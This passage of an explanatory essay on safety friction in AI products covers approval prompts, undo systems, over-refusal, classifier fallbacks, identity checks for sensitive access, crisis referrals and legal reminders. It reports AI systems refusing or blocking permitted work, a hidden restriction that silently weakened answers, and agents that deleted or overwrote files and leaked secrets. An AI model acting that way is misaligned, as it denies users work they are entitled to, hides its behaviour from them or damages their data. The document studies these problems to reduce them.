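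Agents overwrote files in 44 percent of the harmful cases, deleted them in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 31 percent were easy to fix, 29 percent took a lot of work and 40 percent involved permanent loss. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Most of the damage was to files, which can be restored from a saved copy.

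Zhong and colleagues therefore built a filesystem that lets an agent work first and the user decide later. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after every command, shows the agent what changed and lets it undo the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files, and the request names the file instead of the command.

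They tested it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. In eight, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behavior, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot.

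On 112 routine file tasks, the system interrupted users 0.4 times per task, not counting the final review, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Nearly every task succeeded either way. Someone who approves commands without reading them may do the same with a final list of 60 changed files, though by then they can see what happened.

Drafts work similarly for messages. The agent writes the email, and the user reads and sends it. The user still has to decide on every message, but can see the actual text when deciding. Delayed sending takes less effort. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Silence then counts as approval, so a countdown gives no protection when the user is away from the screen.

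Some actions can't be undone, no matter what the software saves. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly restoring the earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change.

A deleted file with no copy fails the first condition. A message that someone has read, a public post and a leaked password all fail the third. The owner can change the password, but that doesn't recover what a thief has already taken. A refund may return the money without reversing everything the payment caused.

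Restoring a file can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a snapshot erased edits a colleague had made after the agent's change. A more careful method merged edits in separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for someone to sort out. An "undo" button on a shared document therefore needs to check whether anyone else has edited it since the agent's change.

Undo may replace fewer approval requests outside coding. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, which is meant for read-only tools, just 31 were in the class for exact restoration and 115 were in the hardest class to reverse. These ratings are rough. When one author reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated most of the others as harder to undo.

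They also replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs from existing tests and simulated saving a copy before the agent added to a private file. This removed one of 1,904 approval requests, because such additions were rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remember past work, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a mistake. Methods for reversing effects in the outside world, such as payments, were even rarer.

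### One request, rewritten

A typical product might show the invoice request like this:

> **Allow the agent to use send_file?**
>
> To: external auditor
>
> Attachment: report.csv
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

If the software can tell that the file contains raw invoice rows, it should block the action and have the agent make a proper summary. But it may know only that the agent built the file from raw rows, which is true of an honest summary too. In that case it has a reason to ask:

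> **Send report.csv to the external auditor?**
>
> You said: "summary totals only."
>
> The agent made this file from raw invoice rows. The software could not confirm that it contains only totals. [Open file] [See steps]
>
> You can't take the file back once the auditor has seen it.
>
> [Make a totals-only file] [Send this file once] [Don't send invoice data]

Quoting the user's instruction in the request lets them compare the action with it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, unsafe approvals fell from 43 to 33 percent when the request also showed the user's restriction and the log. Their recording program recognized 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the restriction, and 30 when it did not.

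The next lines show where the file came from and what information the software lacks. Arranging the facts this way may have helped people only a little, but it meant they didn't have to search the log. The two links let them check the software's statement.

The warning about taking the file back follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues that requests show whether and how the user can reverse an action. For reversible actions, *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps so the user can inspect them before approving.

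The request no longer offers "Always allow" because the risk is in what the file contains, not in who receives it. A rule that allowed every file to the auditor would let the next set of raw rows through without asking the user. "Send this file once" covers only the file on the screen, and if the agent changes that file after the user approves, the software should ask again.

Two buttons replace "Deny" because a plain refusal doesn't settle whether the agent may try another route, as one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees discovered. "Make a totals-only file" rejects this attachment but lets the work continue. "Don't send invoice data" forbids sending the data by any route, so the software has to enforce it for uploads and shared folders as well as email.

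Nobody has tested this exact wording, and it takes longer to read than the original. It would be unnecessary for a request to save report.csv in the user's own folder, since the user could delete the file.

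## When should a chatbot refuse, answer in part or ask for proof of identity?

A refusal is the strongest friction a chatbot can impose because, unlike an approval request, it takes the decision away from the user. A chatbot can err by helping someone do harm or by turning away someone with a legitimate need. Researchers call the latter over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a python process," which means stopping a program written in Python. A model may refuse because the words resemble a request about killing an animal.

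Browsers let people override most warnings because the person who clicks usually bears the risk. When a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the risk falls on other people, so a "continue anyway" button would make little sense.

The earlier cost formula also applies to refusals. A chatbot should refuse when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than the expected value to honest users, (1 − p) × B. L should include only the harm that the answer adds to what the person could have done without it. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and an honest answer is worth $5. If a harmful answer would add $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1 and the chatbot should answer. If it would add $10 million, the expected loss is $100 and the chatbot should refuse, although it will turn away 99,999 honest people for each dangerous one. Partial answers and identity checks are meant to help more of those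 honest people.

### Counting needless refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound dangerous. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two widely used collections, XSTest (2024) with 250 handwritten requests and OR-Bench (2025) with 80,000. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a second model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

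Current models rarely fail the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for six models, including Claude Opus 5. When only unanimous refusals were counted, the models declined between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the XSTest requests. On FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless requests, they declined between 15.2 and 45.2 percent. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect on one test and badly overcautious on another. Because the tests deliberately collect awkward cases, neither range measures how often a model refuses ordinary requests.

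It also matters which part of the product refuses. A classifier may stop a request before the model answers, the model may refuse, or a filter may remove the finished answer. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4 percent of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier, so retraining the model to be less cautious would have removed only about a quarter of it.

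The refusal rates that companies publish with new models may leave out blocks by safeguards added later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. It reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Anthropic ran those tests without the product's extra safeguards, so users of Fable 5.1 could be blocked far more often than the result suggests.

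Models also still trade off answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. By contrast, in cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

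OpenAI used to train its models to decide from a request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. Its decision depended on the user's intent as implied by the wording, although the danger lay in the answer.

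With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method it calls safe completion, which judges the content of the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI then trains it further by scoring its answers:

reward = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer that seriously violates the policy gets s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe general explanation with h = 0.6 earns 0.6, while a bare refusal with h = 0.1 earns 0.1. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

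The formula can also reward small violations. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation might get s = 0.8 and so a reward of 0.8, which is more than the safe explanation gets. How often that happens depends on how harshly OpenAI scores minor violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. A model graded the answers. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Safety was otherwise similar, except that safe completion did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

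GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, mostly agreed with the model grader. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent.

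The helpfulness scores from the model grader are harder to interpret. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal gets 1, a refusal with safety advice gets 2, and a refusal with alternatives that advance the user's goal gets 3. A model can gain two points without giving any of the information the user wanted. This probably explains much of the biggest improvement, a gain of more than one point on malicious requests.

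*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) scores such answers differently. Its human graders had to count a response as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information. When GPT-5 was asked the fireworks question, it recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers, but gave no numbers. This answer would probably earn 3 points from OpenAI's grader and count as a refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*. Both judgments are reasonable, so a company should report separately how often users got what they asked for and how often they got something else useful.

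Partial answers work best when honest users need less detail than dangerous ones. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, and that is enough for most car owners. But a scientist developing a live vaccine may need to grow the pathogen itself, and a general answer would withhold the dangerous details from the scientist as well as from an attacker.

### How often classifiers interrupt ordinary work

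When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send flagged requests to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. This is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate per request would be much lower. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, fewer than 1 request in 390 would be flagged.

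But flags were especially common in biology, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity. The low average therefore did not reflect what biologists experienced. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

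In August, Anthropic narrowed the safeguards by retraining the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

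In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Some of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It still isn't allowed to test a system by attacking it, write exploits or look for flaws in compiled programs. The classifiers flagged practically all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test, so the narrower rules didn't visibly weaken detection there. The classifiers still blocked more defensive coding work than the safeguards on Opus 5 did.

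Neither percentage gives the false-alarm rate. An 85 percent reduction would leave a classifier flagging 13.5 percent of harmless biology questions if it had started at 90 percent, but only 1.5 percent if it had started at 10 percent. To judge the result, a company's users need the remaining rate, preferably split by type of work.

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that, without notifying users, weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Willison (2026) drew attention to the practice in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Tech Jack Solutions reports that within two days of the launch, Anthropic had acknowledged making the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden restriction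 with a visible fallback.

A visible refusal is more annoying than a hidden restriction but much safer to work with. Hiding a restriction may make it harder for an attacker to find its limits. However, honest users may rely on the weakened answer or blame themselves for the poor result, and they can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

### Checking who is asking

A user who says "I'm a security researcher" gives a chatbot little evidence that this is true. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models sometimes refused more often when the request invoked legal authority, and it cites a similar finding about explicit authorization in cybersecurity. Anthropic found the opposite problem in Mythos 5.1, which accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Such claims may therefore lead a chatbot to refuse an honest professional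 or help someone who is lying.

Anthropic and OpenAI let some users prove who they are outside the conversation. Suppose 10,000 people want help with a sensitive task and ten of them are malicious. Refusing everyone stops all ten but also turns away 9,990 honest people. If an identity check admits 90 percent of the honest people and one of the malicious ones, it turns away 999 honest people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the malicious user who gets through could do, so a company should require stronger proof for more dangerous capabilities.

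Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does this with three levels of access. The table shows its rules as of December 2, 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks to test security, writing exploits | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
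| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| What applicants must show | Identity and a description of their work; organizations also attest to security controls | Evidence of security work or credentials, plus stricter controls | Authority to test such systems, plus the strictest controls |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

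Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference, and no request is allowed if the user states a malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on work their level allows.

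Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they will do with the answer, and a thief could take over an approved account. The program therefore also requires organizations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication. Participants generally must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

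OpenAI started a similar program in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. As of June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gave verified defenders more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, required stronger verification and supported authorized attacks to test security. Approved users could still be refused, and they could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

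The biology programs are more restrictive. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organizations. Applicants must verify their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. The terms also require them to name a person who watches for insider threats and to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. Organizations that need OpenAI's strongest biology capabilities must seek access to another model, GPT-Rosalind.

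Most researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus models in August, according to Anthropic. By September, the company had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It has since introduced the program as a way for life science professionals to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

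Verification can give qualified people access to help that they couldn't have obtained by explaining themselves in the chat. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude blocked a security researcher's work on a computer worm, then allowed work on the unchanged worm after Anthropic reviewed the researcher's application.

But established institutions can more easily supply the evidence that companies ask for. A small security-testing firm without recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. An independent researcher can't apply for that level, and an independent biologist doesn't qualify for OpenAI's biology program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Companies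 should track how many legitimate applicants they reject and how long the others wait, just as Google had to count both the honest users and the attackers who failed its login challenges.

### What people do after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can rephrase the request, explain its purpose, give up or try another product. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) examined emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations and found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, the user either escalated or stopped interacting. The paper recommends that chatbots acknowledge the user's point of view and offer a constructive next step.

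Needless refusals could also teach people to treat every refusal as negotiable. Browser users overrode the warnings that were usually wrong, and honest chatbot users have even less reason to trust refusals. People can learn to trust malware warnings that turn out to be right, but those who know their purpose is harmless will see nearly every refusal as a mistake. If a second attempt works, they have good reason to try again next time.

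The comparison with browser warnings has limits. Rewording a request takes some thought, unlike clicking through a warning. Adding context after a refusal can also supply information the chatbot was missing. A nurse who explains that a question about an overdose concerns a patient is correcting a misunderstanding, but a log would show a refusal followed by another attempt, just as it would for someone who won't accept "no".

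*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* doesn't establish whether needless refusals make people more persistent when a later refusal is justified. A company could test this when it introduces a more accurate classifier, by giving the new version to a random half of its users for a few months and comparing how often people in each group keep pursuing a request after a justified refusal. If needless refusals do make people more persistent, the group with the old classifier should persist more often. The company should also count people who leave after a refusal, because those who switch to a less careful product no longer appear in the log but are no safer.

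A refusal can include a legitimate next step. If verified access exists for the task, the chatbot should tell the user and link to the application. The security researcher with the worm learned that proof of identity could change the answer, which is much better than learning that rewording the request might.

### Labels and disclaimers

A warning label or disclaimer is the weakest form of friction because the user gets the answer anyway. OpenAI removed some content warnings from ChatGPT in 2025. If a label neither changes the answer nor tells the user what to do differently, removing it reduces safety very little and gives people one fewer message to learn to ignore.

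Medical disclaimers have a clearer purpose, since people may mistake a fluent answer for a professional opinion. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each of several models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

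The decline in disclaimers is real but smaller than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The count also leaves out advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the chatbot is an AI. For medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6 to 1.05 percent, but its own rates for the four 2025 models average about 10 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to about 41 percent of its answers about images, while the other three almost never did.

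Even when disclaimers were common, they were often missing where they were most needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. The models that interpreted images did somewhat better, adding disclaimers more often when an image showed signs of serious disease. More accurate models used fewer disclaimers, which would be sensible if their remaining errors were rare and harmless, but the study didn't test that.

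Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Research on warnings supports adapting disclaimers but gives a reason to doubt including one in every answer. If every answer has a disclaimer, its presence doesn't show people which answers to check. The study also measured only whether disclaimers appeared, not whether anyone acted on them. For a question about combining two drugs, the chatbot could instead name the fact that might change its advice, such as the patient's kidney function, and tell the user to check with a pharmacist before combining the drugs.

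## Do crisis referrals, alerts to other people and repeated reminders work?

Refusing to describe a method of suicide does not by itself help the person who asked, so companies add messages that point to help outside the conversation. A crisis referral gives the user a hotline or another source of help and lets them decide whether to use it. An alert notifies someone else, such as a parent, that the user may be in danger. A routine reminder appears on a schedule, whether or not anything is wrong, with a suggestion to take a break or a statement that the user is talking to an AI.

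### What ChatGPT does

ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, uses crisis referrals, alerts to other people and repeated reminders. It encourages people who mention suicide or self-harm to contact a crisis line, emergency services or someone they trust, and it can show a "Help is available" card with a local number.

Parents can get alerts only if they have linked their account to their teenager's, and either can unlink them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, trained reviewers assess serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI notifies the parent. Alerts about violence may follow a different process. The alert names the type of concern but includes nothing from the conversation. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some cases.

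OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose one person for OpenAI to alert, who has to accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a brief message, and aims to do so in under an hour. The warning gives users a chance to reach out themselves, but they could also respond by removing the contact.

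### Why most flags would be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change substantially.

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of the cases it should flag and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a difficult judgment about language.

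| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No explicit signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

About 12 percent of the flags are correct, which means 7.4 false flags for each correct one. Acting on every flag therefore does more good than harm only if responding to a correct flag helps, on average, more than 7.4 times as much as responding to a false one hurts.

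A referral card easily meets that standard. Someone who didn't need it loses a few seconds, and some of the people flagged by mistake may be in distress that they haven't put into words. An alert to a parent reveals something private about a teenager, who was perhaps only writing a short story. A visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous, and someone who gets one by mistake may never confide in a chatbot again.

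Even when a classifier correctly detects a risk of suicide, the resulting alert can do harm by going to the wrong person. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested OpenAI's version for teenagers with invented characters, including a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. One of the testers' messages said that contacting the father would put the teenager's life at risk.

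Human review removes many false alarms, but it also discards some correct flags and takes staff time. If reviewers confirmed 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the false ones, OpenAI would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so 71 percent would be right. The overall catch rate would fall from 90 to 81 percent. At ten minutes per case, review would require about 47 full-time reviewers for every million users covered. OpenAI calls its team small, which suggests that few users have set up alerts, or that its classifier flags far fewer people than the one in this example and probably misses more of those in danger.

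When OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, it accepted that some would be false and argued that this was better than staying silent. It was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services. Alerting a parent and contacting emergency services should have different thresholds, because a worried parent can begin by asking their child a question.

### Do the alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked them to parents and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI then explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send one. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many, which weakens the result.

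Two accounts that testers used for weeks did produce alerts. On one, before OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the other, after the launch, one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating each came within an hour of testing on that topic. A parent needs one alert about a crisis rather than one for every message, so Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, makes the second result sound worse than it was. But neither of those alerts showed when the conversation had happened, and OpenAI sent no more as the testers kept writing about the same dangers, so a parent who overlooked the first email would not have been alerted again.

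Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes, but four alerts on two accounts are too few to establish this. If true, it would be a serious flaw, because a teenager who had only asked about homework could disclose a crisis without setting off an alert. The tests also didn't measure false alarms, so a system that alerted parents at every mention of sadness would have passed.

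Some mental health apps for teenagers did much better in the organization's other tests, phoning a parent within 15 minutes of a disclosure. These apps have an easier problem, because more of their users are likely to be in trouble. If 15 percent of an app's users showed explicit signs, 94 percent of the flags from the classifier in the example above would be correct. A general chatbot can't match the apps' speed without sending many more false alerts.

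For adults, the main obstacle may be that few people know Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned in ChatGPT. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked, the chatbot's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when it detects that someone is struggling.

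A crisis is a bad time to ask someone to choose a contact. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, which makes them unlikely to nominate a friend. In focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside's suicide-prevention charity, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. OpenAI could let everyone choose one when they open an account, as doctors' offices do with emergency contacts.

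### Do people use a referral?

A referral can fail because the chatbot doesn't give it or because the user doesn't act on it. Common Sense Media tested how often ChatGPT gives one, using 201 messages that child psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or a medical service in 77 percent of its answers before its teen version launched and 74 percent afterwards. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these changes.

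ChatGPT also gave unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. Common Sense Media counts a suggestion to see a doctor as a resource, so some of these may have been sensible advice. It worries that teenagers who keep getting unnecessary referrals will stop reading them before one matters, as habituation would predict.

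The best evidence on what people do after a crisis referral comes from Koko, an online peer-support service. In *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8 percent said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services Koko suggested. The most common reasons they gave for not using them were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

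The researchers randomly gave some users a short exercise that addressed such reasons. Several hours later, those users reported using crisis services 23 percent more than the others did. This is encouraging, but only 41 percent of participants answered the follow-up, and their use of services was self-reported. The trial also tested the exercise with only a single referral, so it can't show how people feel when they see the same card for the tenth time, or whether they still read it.

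A repeated card is likely to irritate people who just want to chat, since they have already declined what it offers. A chatbot could instead ask what is stopping them from calling. ChatGPT, however, seems to have become less likely to ask questions. Before the launch, virtually all its answers to the 201 serious test messages included at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13 percent did afterwards.

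### Warnings to people searching for abuse images

Much more direct evidence on warnings that offer help comes from the pornography site Pornhub. From March 2022 to August 2023, people in Britain who searched the site for terms associated with child sexual abuse got no results. Instead, they saw a warning that such material is illegal, and a simple chatbot called reThink offered them Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual behavior.

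*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the project. The chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or online chats. That is roughly one call or chat for every 41,000 appearances. In 82 percent of the sessions that triggered the warning, the user didn't appear to search for such material again. These searches also became less frequent on the site over the period.

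The evaluation had no randomized comparison group, and some users may have gone elsewhere. The block could also explain much of the change, because people have little reason to repeat a search that returns nothing. A randomized experiment gives better evidence that the warning itself matters. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues built a fake website for *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022) and showed visitors either no message or one of several warnings. People who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter.

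A company that counted only helpline calls would have judged reThink a failure, while counting only abandoned searches would have hidden how few people sought help. The sixty-eight conversations may still justify a message that costs almost nothing to show, if even a few of them prevented abuse. But the 82 percent figure isn't evidence that a chatbot's crisis referrals work. The warning was meant to stop searches for illegal images, so a person who stops has done what was intended. A person who stops mentioning suicide after seeing a hotline card may have found help or may have given up on the conversation.

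### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York's AI companion law both cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) sets out New York's reminder duty. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) lists the duty's effective date as November 5, 2025.

| | California | New York |
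|---|---|---|
| Who must be told it is an AI | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person; every user the operator knows is a minor | Every user |
| At the start | No fixed schedule | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
| During continuing use | At least every three hours, for known minors | At least every three hours, for everyone |
| Break reminder | Yes, in the same three-hour message | No |

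Both states also require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) sets out New York's requirement. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many referrals they issued. That number doesn't measure whether the referrals worked, because it doesn't record how many users called. A company could also raise it by sending hotline cards to people with questions about ADHD.

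A New Yorker who talks to a companion for half an hour every evening could see the notice 365 times a year without ever reaching the three-hour mark. California's law would never require the timed reminder for a teenager with the same routine. The law also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction. If the timer restarts with each new chat, a teenager who switches chats could spend the whole evening in the app without getting a reminder. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 messages to ChatGPT for Teens, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split among several chats.

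In September 2026, California's governor signed more bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### Could reminders make lonely people feel worse?

Reminders are meant to address the risk that people can become too attached to software that seems to care about them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among people who disclosed more to chatbots in conversations mainly for companionship. The paper recommends making it explicit that a chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. But the finding is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply have more to disclose.

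A reminder that a chatbot isn't human also gives no new information to users who already know this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions and found that people attached emotional significance to their conversations with AI although they knew it was artificial. Some had turned to it because the people around them weren't giving enough support. For these people, the notice may be a reminder of what is missing from their lives.

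The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that mandatory reminders could backfire by making isolated people feel more alone. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) described feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI," because there seemed to be no one else. A reminder hadn't prompted the remark, but it shows that the thought of confiding in an AI can hurt. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) provide experimental support in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI.

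Feeling less heard for a moment doesn't necessarily cause lasting harm, and it might even be useful if it sends someone back to their friends. The argument therefore depends on what people do after the reminder. Someone with friends may close the app and call one, but someone without them may close it and have nobody to talk to, or keep using it and feel worse about doing so.

Break reminders avoid this problem, since they don't comment on what the user is talking to, but they may do very little. The closest evidence comes from gambling. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Auer and Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 games in a row. A plain version led people to stop in 0.67 percent of sessions. A version that told players how unusual such long sessions were, and offered advice, roughly doubled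 that to 1.39 percent, but nearly everyone still kept playing.

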